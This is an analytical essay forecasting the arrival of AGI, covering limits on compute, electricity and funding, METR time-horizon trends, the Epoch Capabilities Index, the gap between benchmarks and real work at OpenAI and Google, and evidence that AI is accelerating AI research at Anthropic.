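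Prices already point to a shortage. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting AI chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Memory could be a bottleneck as well as TSMC. Its share of the component costs of AI chips has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63% now, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

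### Electricity

80,000 Hours calculates that if chip sales hold steady, AI will use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that share to 40% or more. The country would have to build many power plants very quickly, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers could delay construction.

The price of electricity is unlikely to stop the growth in AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Even if electricity made up the whole running cost, tripling its price would add only $1.8 billion a year, and an owner who had already spent $38 billion would pay that to keep the chips running. Companies can also build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, so power seems more likely to delay growth than to cap it.

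### Data and researchers

In 2024, Epoch listed training data as one of four possible limits on scaling, but it now looks less serious. Developers can produce more data by saving a model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, then training the next model on them. Companies also got a one-time gain from expanding reinforcement learning. It used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so they could expand it much faster than their total computing power. It now uses more than half, so it can't keep growing faster than the total for much longer.

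The number of AI researchers is harder to increase than the number of chips. Each discovery makes the next one more difficult, so steady progress requires a growing workforce. 80,000 Hours thinks there will be enough talent until the end of the decade, after which the supply will tighten unless AI can do the work by then. Slower growth in compute would also slow research, because researchers need compute to run experiments.

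### What a slowdown does to the hazard rate

At the rates 80,000 Hours uses, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. If yearly growth in compute dropped from fourfold to 1.5-fold while algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. A 144-fold increase would then take about 3.3 years (log 144 / log 4.5).

A hypothetical forecaster illustrates how this affects the yearly chance of AGI. She thinks AGI needs between 1 times and 10 billion times the effective compute that companies have at the start of 2027, and she gives each of the ten factors of ten in that range the same probability. Twelvefold growth covers slightly more than one factor of ten a year, so she gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving in 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, she gives it a 16% chance of arriving that year, because each year without AGI rules out part of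 the range. Her estimate for 2031 depends on whether growth slows after 2030.

| Yearly growth in compute from 2031 | Yearly algorithmic gains from 2031 | Time for a 144-fold increase | Hazard rate in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.0 years | 19% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.5 years | 15% |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.3 years | 11% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 6.1 years | 6% |

The last row resembles the case in which both compute and the research workforce slow sharply, where 80,000 Hours expects two years' progress to take five to seven years. It therefore concludes that the period from about 2028 to 2032 is decisive. Before the inputs run short, AI may become good enough to do much of the research itself, or earn enough to pay for far more chips. If neither happens, the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, falls. 80,000 Hours gives a 30% chance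 that transformative AI arrives before 2036 but not in the fast scenario.

The argument is weaker if algorithms matter more than 80,000 Hours assumes. With tenfold yearly gains in efficiency, the same drop in compute growth would stretch two years of progress to 2.7 years instead of 3.3. The forecaster's even spread of probability is also an assumption. Someone who thinks AGI needs only a hundred times more effective compute would expect it before any of these limits apply.

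### Whether AI revenue can pay for the next round

80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year, more than tripling each year. That revenue easily covers a $10 billion training run. A further hundredfold increase in scale would cost trillions, which the companies could afford only if revenue stayed on trend and reached $10 trillion around 2030.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give limited evidence on whether customers cover the cost of computing. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. The company attributed its $567 million operating loss to computing rented at short notice, which costs much more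 than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge and share-based pay, it had a margin of 15%. Customers are therefore roughly covering the cost of today's computing.

Future costs are much larger. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within a year and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to Lü (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. The payments due within a year about equal the company's annualized third-quarter revenue, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* noted. The payments to 2030 average about $105 billion a year. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, as it did last quarter, Anthropic would need average sales of about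 $180 billion a year. That is 2.7 times the present rate, which a year of growth at the current pace would be enough to reach.

But meeting those commitments would not keep Anthropic's computing growing as fast as it is now. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the company's spending on compute at close to $40 billion a year, growing fourfold annually. At that pace, Anthropic would spend a total of $447.5 billion over about two years, and by late 2029 it would need more than $2.5 trillion a year. Revenue looks sufficient to fund the expansion until about 2028, but continuing it beyond then depends on AI becoming far more valuable than it is today.

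Lenders have so far helped to cover the difference between what AI companies spend and what they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind infrastructure that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annual revenue. In the largest deal, investors lend to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses. The largest protected portion of the debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected portion, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

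That is good evidence about tens of billions of dollars but weaker evidence about trillions. Google guarantees some of the data-centre rents, and both Google and Broadcom profit from AI spending, so a slump could hurt the borrower and its guarantors together. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments also depend on conditions such as its partners finding finance. Lü reports that the company warned that tighter credit could delay this capacity, shrink it or make it more expensive.

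### From computing power to AGI

None of this establishes how much compute AGI needs. The best-known attempt to estimate that is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra derived possible training requirements from biology and projected when a developer could afford them. For the lowest anchor, she assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which comes to 10²⁴ calculations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest anchor was 10⁴¹, the estimate of the computation performed over the course of evolution, which Davidson borrowed for his prior.

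She gave most weight to estimates in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and use past machine learning results to work out how much training it would need. That amount depends on how long the system must act before it can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, while a business plan may take years to prove right or wrong.

On the supply side, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Her median forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, was about 2050. In 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that it might learn to do so from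 fairly short tasks such as coding.

Both supply assumptions now look slow, because efficiency triples each year, which halves the compute needed about every eight months, and training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. But GPT-4's training took about 20 times as many calculations as the lowest anchor, and Grok 4's about 500 times as many, and neither model is AGI. A defender of the method can reply that today's algorithms learn less efficiently than brains do, which raises the compute requirement. The forecast date then depends on the size of that gap, which nobody has measured.

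The lowest anchor implies that AGI should have arrived by now. Under the highest, AGI would arrive around 2039 if effective compute grows 12-fold a year from Grok 4's level, or around 2045 if growth in compute falls to 1.5-fold a year in 2029.

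## Test scores and task lengths: extrapolating what AI can do

Since nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, many forecasters measure what AI systems can do now and extend the trend. Most tests are poorly suited to this because models soon get nearly every question right, and the harder test that replaces the old one uses a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a forecaster in 2013 with a chart of speech-recognition scores, who might have predicted the scores for 2015 but could not have used the chart to predict that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

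METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a person, a scale that covers both easy and hard ones. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest are single steps that take a programmer one to 30 seconds, and the hardest take more than 20 hours. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

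METR then times people who know the field but have not seen the task. According to the blog emptysqua.re, people earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed.

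Next, each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight according to the website 4o4-ai. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which works out as h divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If b is 0.5, so that the curve is flatter, it is only a sixteenth.

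A three-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person. The model may finish such a task in ten minutes, and it will still fail some tasks that take a person five minutes.

METR calculates the margin of error by re-estimating the horizon many times from random selections of its tasks and attempts, then reporting the range that contains 95% of the results. The table gives 50% horizons. The figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 are based on a revised set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, and those for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026).

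| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

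According to 80,000 Hours, the best models' time horizons had passed 16 hours by September 2026, beyond the range the original tasks could measure. Their 80% horizon was about three hours.

### How fast the horizon grows

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR found a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with the revised set. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range from 3.7 to 5.1. 80,000 Hours uses four months.

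The 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate over the past year. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. An increase from there to three hours in September 2026 is 2.8 doublings in 13 months, or one every 4.6 months, although METR changed its tasks during that time.

Individual horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend, mainly because METR has so few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticized the first set for having just 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range where most of the progress in 2025 fell. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. None of its roughly 230 tasks took longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) said in March that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two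 in either direction. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could show the limits of its abilities.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the recorded human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, and including people who failed the tasks raised them by 28–47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the error would grow with task difficulty.

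METR has responded to the shortage by changing what it tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the time-horizon chart with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress on some of these tasks remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

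### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon describes one kind of work, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Newer versions of both models now lead the index.

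Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Using its own version of the index, OpenAI estimates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its version than on the original.

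Among models with a METR result, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that ratio, a gain of fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's trend, but it is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because the ratio comes from METR's own results and many of the benchmarks reward the same skills in coding and mathematics.

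The index also has no natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares it with temperature. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heat everywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that a model's step from 150 to 155 is as large an improvement as one from 160 to 165. A straight line on the ECI chart is good evidence that the next model will score higher, but poor evidence about how many steps remain before AGI.

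### Mathematics

AI has improved fastest at mathematics. Epoch AI built a test called FrontierMath from original problems. The easiest quarter resemble Mathematical Olympiad problems, and many of the hardest quarter would need a specialist in the right branch of mathematics. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 could solve almost none of the problems on the test, but that December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25%. Epoch later added an even harder set, Tier 4, which GPT-6 Astra had largely solved by September 2026, little more than a year after Epoch released it. The 80,000 Hours article had forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

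Epoch has moved on to questions nobody had answered. FrontierMath: Open Problems contains 50 of them, each with a program that can check a proposed solution, and AI had solved six by September. That month, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled more than 100 open problems. AI systems have also solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, and 80,000 Hours says they seem to have done the equivalent of about a thousand years of thinking to do so.

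These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, where nobody can check an answer as easily as a computer checks a proof. The speed at which AI has improved in mathematics is therefore something like an upper limit on how fast it might improve in other fields.

### Office work

Results are less impressive when models are tested on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

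The levels are low, but here too they seem to be rising fast. 80,000 Hours cites rapid gains on GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. It also quotes one demanding customer, the hedge-fund founder Ken Griffin, who in January 2026 dismissed AI's work beyond the first few sentences as garbage. In May he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what people with doctorates in finance had done in weeks or months.

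METR has also measured time horizons outside software. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a way to estimate a horizon from a benchmark's overall success rate, without results for each task. On METR's own tasks, these estimates were within a factor of two of those from the full method. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found similar rates of progress in the other fields it measured and on the messier tasks in its own set.

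Even the "messier" tasks in the 2025 study were less messy than some real work. METR scores messiness from 0 to 16, based on features of real work such as unclear goals. Second Thoughts notes that the study's longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Hardly any of the tasks required dealing with other people.

### Revenue

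Todd prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is harder to game. A company can train a model to do well on a test, but customers keep paying only if the model is useful to them. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew about threefold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it grew at a yearly rate of 5.5-fold, down from the eightfold rate Todd had measured in the spring.

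Revenue would reach $10 trillion in mid-2029 if it kept growing 5.5-fold a year, or around the end of 2030 if it grew threefold a year. That is about 9% of what the world now produces in a year. 80,000 Hours argues that AI that generated this much revenue would probably be close to AGI, meaning it could do most remote work.

Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, which raises the total's growth rate even if neither company grows faster. Now that Anthropic has caught up, it can't gain much more by taking customers from OpenAI.

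The extrapolation is also partly circular. If only something like AGI can earn $10 trillion a year, then assuming that revenue will stay on trend up to that level assumes that AGI will arrive. Revenue is better evidence about the present, because it shows that the benchmark gains of the past three years were worth a great deal of money to customers.

### Extending the trend

To turn METR's chart into a date, a forecaster has to pick a reliability, a target and a growth rate. A common target is a working month, about 167 hours. At 80% reliability, going from three-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks requires 5.8 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in August 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would reach them in early 2030.

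Either rate is plausible. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the faster growth since 2024 to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large part of computing power, which it already does. If the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, AI will be able to do month-long tasks in about March 2029.

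Others expect growth to speed up, arguing that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks will have learned most of what it needs for tasks that take several months. A reader of Todd's article replied that people don't work that way, since a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week feature alone is still far from able to guide a large project for a year.

### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

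The strongest challenge to these dates is *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), in which the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

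| Starting point, autumn 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 16 hours | 3.4 | late 2027 | about September 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success: 3 hours | 5.8 | August 2028 | early 2030 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes | 9.3 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Google's internal tasks, 80% success: 9 minutes | 10.1 | early 2030 | second half of 2032 |

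Starting from OpenAI's 16 minutes instead of METR's three hours therefore pushes the forecast back by 14 months at the fast rate and about two years at the slow one. The delay is smaller than the gap might suggest because exponential growth quickly makes up for a low starting point. Naam accepts this, but he also claims that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend implies, which would damage the forecast more.

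OpenAI got these figures by having an AI classifier go through records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, according to its September post *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The task lengths are therefore estimates, whereas METR got most of its lengths for shorter tasks by timing people. The successes also include tasks in which a researcher stepped in to help, which happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

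OpenAI's November update reported that agents' success rate at finishing tasks on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These four numbers allow a rough check of Naam's claim. Fitting METR's kind of curve to them, with every task assigned its group's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours), gives the following horizons.

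| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew nearly as fast as the horizon on METR's benchmark, and at that pace it would reach a working month in spring 2029. At 80% success, it barely grew and would not reach a working month until about 2041. The 80% estimate is less reliable because it uses a curve drawn through two points and extended far below the shortest tasks in the data. However, it is close to Naam's figure, which draws on more of OpenAI's data.

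The rows differ because the curve became flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with length. For example, if 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

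The same flattening appears on METR's tasks. In METR's first measurements of GPT-5, its 80% horizon was between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about one hour, compared with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Forecasts based on the 50% horizon don't account for this gap, and even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks.

OpenAI's figures have another weakness as evidence of a trend. The company warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give its agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported. Researchers may learn to give agents the tasks they do well, which raises the success rate. They may also try harder tasks as the agents improve, which lowers the rate and hides progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Google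 published figures for only one period, so they don't show whether performance is improving.

### How large the gap is

Naam puts the benchmark estimates at 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, both projected from ECI scores. METR's tests had found only about three hours at an 80% success rate. Using that measured figure instead, the gap is about 11-fold for OpenAI and 20-fold for Google. In the spring, Todd had used a similar conversion to predict about six hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which reached four on Naam's chart.

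METR had expected a gap of roughly that size. It times people who are new to the task, and by its estimate someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe one of its own researchers, a 16-minute task in its data could count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale, and the two sets of data would nearly agree. But a month of an experienced employee's work would also count as up to ten months on that scale, so the later dates in the table would still be the right ones for replacing that employee.

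METR also found in its own research that passing automated tests can overstate how finished an AI's code is. In METR (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real software projects and passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed a sample of its work by hand and judged that none of it was usable as it stood, although the code mostly did its main job.

Defenders of the trend reply that such gaps change the starting point but not the growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, even for tasks like METR's, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. It still concludes that the error moves the date by no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the fast rate. The defenders' reply holds only if AI is improving as quickly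 at real work as on the benchmark. OpenAI's figures support that assumption at 50% success but cast doubt on it at 80%.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite criticism. People fail long tasks too, so requiring a fixed 80% success rate may hold AI to a standard that the people it would replace don't meet. The analysis instead estimates the length of the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubles every 1.9 months, a trend that would lead to human-level horizons in 2026 or 2027. The result depends heavily on how often the testers failed, and people hired for a few hours have less reason to persist than employees whose jobs depend on finishing.

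### Which task length would count as AGI

A better benchmark would narrow the range of dates for month-long tasks, but it couldn't establish that month-long tasks are the right target. 80,000 Hours thinks a model that completes month-long tasks on METR's tests may be about as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. It expects a model that can do year-long coding tasks to also handle messier office tasks of several days or weeks, which it calls close to AGI but not quite there. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that AI would double the speed of research inside the companies once it can do tasks of roughly six months. Researchers have begun to measure this speed-up directly.

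At 80% success on METR's tasks, AI is 1.4 doublings away from a task length of a full working day and would reach it between March and July 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.4 doublings away, and AI would reach it in late 2029 at the fast rate or early 2032 at the slow one. The choice of target therefore moves the date by two and a half to nearly five years, and the chart provides no basis for preferring one target to another.

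There may be no single task length that would indicate AGI. In the same autumn, AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and failed one in five 16-minute requests at OpenAI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers law as well as software, and a lawyer does thousands of short tasks a year that depend on knowing the client and noticing when the instructions make no sense. An AI system could finish a year-long programming project and still fail at those tasks.

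## Studies of AI speeding up AI research

An AI system that fails at legal work can still bring AGI closer if it helps researchers build its successor sooner. If the successor helps even more, the model after that comes sooner still. If this recursive self-improvement has begun to speed up research, forecasts that extend past trends will give dates that are too late.

On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that AI was probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because the company used AI in its own research. No other evidence changed forecasts as much in late 2026.

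Part of the reason is that, at twice the old pace, the four years from 2027 to 2030 would bring eight years' worth of progress. Someone who had thought AGI was eight years away would now expect it by the end of 2030, even if the speed-up never grew. The finding also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Companies had claimed large gains before, but this time outsiders who doubted such claims examined the private data and agreed.

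### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, staff numbers, internal surveys, and figures for training compute and for spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

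The main evidence METR could publish is the record of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and evidence it couldn't publish, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval covers only error in fitting lines to the scores, while METR's wider range also has to allow for flaws in the index.

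The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz grants that, using only public models, one could still argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

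METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It also looked for bottlenecks that might hold back progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data, computing power for training or experiments, or possible improvements to algorithms. It found no significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident in that finding because its view changed several times as it learned more.

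Outsiders can't check most of this. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models.

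Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR got a factor of 1.97 when it ran the company's private figures. In a separate review, METR concluded that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic may have had a reason to overstate it instead, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors might have welcomed news that its research was accelerating.

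Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, and crossing it has consequences under the policy. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026)). Anthropic first told investors that it might cross the threshold imminently, and has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed it.

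### Faster workers, faster research and better models

Anthropic employees reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimates that the company is progressing only twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because individual productivity, the speed of a company's research and the growth of its models' capabilities are different quantities.

Personal uplift is how many times faster someone works with AI than without it. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes her coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, she does her whole job only about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 / (1/2 + 1/24) ≈ 1.8.

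An AI company's research speeds up less than its researchers do. If they design experiments faster but have no more chips to run them on, the experiments wait in a queue. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered AI that would help Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. He estimated that this would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relation holds at other speeds, the pace of progress rises with roughly the 0.4 power of staff speed, and doubling that pace would require staff to work about 5.6 times as fast.

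Capability growth also depends on training compute, which researchers can't increase by working faster. If algorithms improved twice as fast, their yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold, and growth in effective compute from twelvefold to 36-fold. Since each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount to test scores, scores would rise only 1.4 times as fast (log 36 / log 12). Doubling the pace of score gains without faster growth in training compute would require algorithms to improve 3.3 times as fast. If the AECI follows effective compute, METR's finding implies a larger change in research than "twice as fast" suggests.

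Forecasts of AGI depend on how fast AI capabilities grow, but as METR (2026) points out, nobody can observe that growth until a model with the new capabilities exists. Studies of people at work can give an earlier indication.

### Developer trials

The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up a person's work is a randomized trial. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. AI has since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies, but the trial is still the best evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

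In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up in which developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The method had also become less reliable. It requires people to do some tasks without AI, and many of those who expected AI to help them most were no longer willing to, so the follow-up probably missed the heaviest users. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks to suit their AI agents. METR expects these problems to grow as AI improves, which would make larger speedups harder to measure.

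### Surveys, polls and lines of code

Asking people how much AI helps them is far easier than running a trial, and the benefits they report have grown quickly. The first two rows below come from a survey by METR (2026) and the others from staff at Anthropic.

| Date | AI used | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, recalled a year later | Various tools | Work worth 1.3 times as much |
| March 2026 | Various tools | Work worth twice as much |
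| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times as productive |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times as productive |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's most capable internal model | About 12 times as productive |

AI usually increases the speed of work more than its value. People in METR's survey typically said that they worked three times as fast with AI, but that their work was worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. One likely reason is that people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a chart that once took an afternoon may now take five minutes, but it may not have been worth an afternoon of work.

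METR treats the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence. Staff gave it in informal Slack polls without much thought, and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Todd contrasted the fourfold gain that staff reported in the spring with an estimated true gain of about 1.6-fold. Greenblatt gives the same figure for AI's speedup of engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before Mythos Preview, up from 1.4 at the start of the year (*My picture of the present in AI*).

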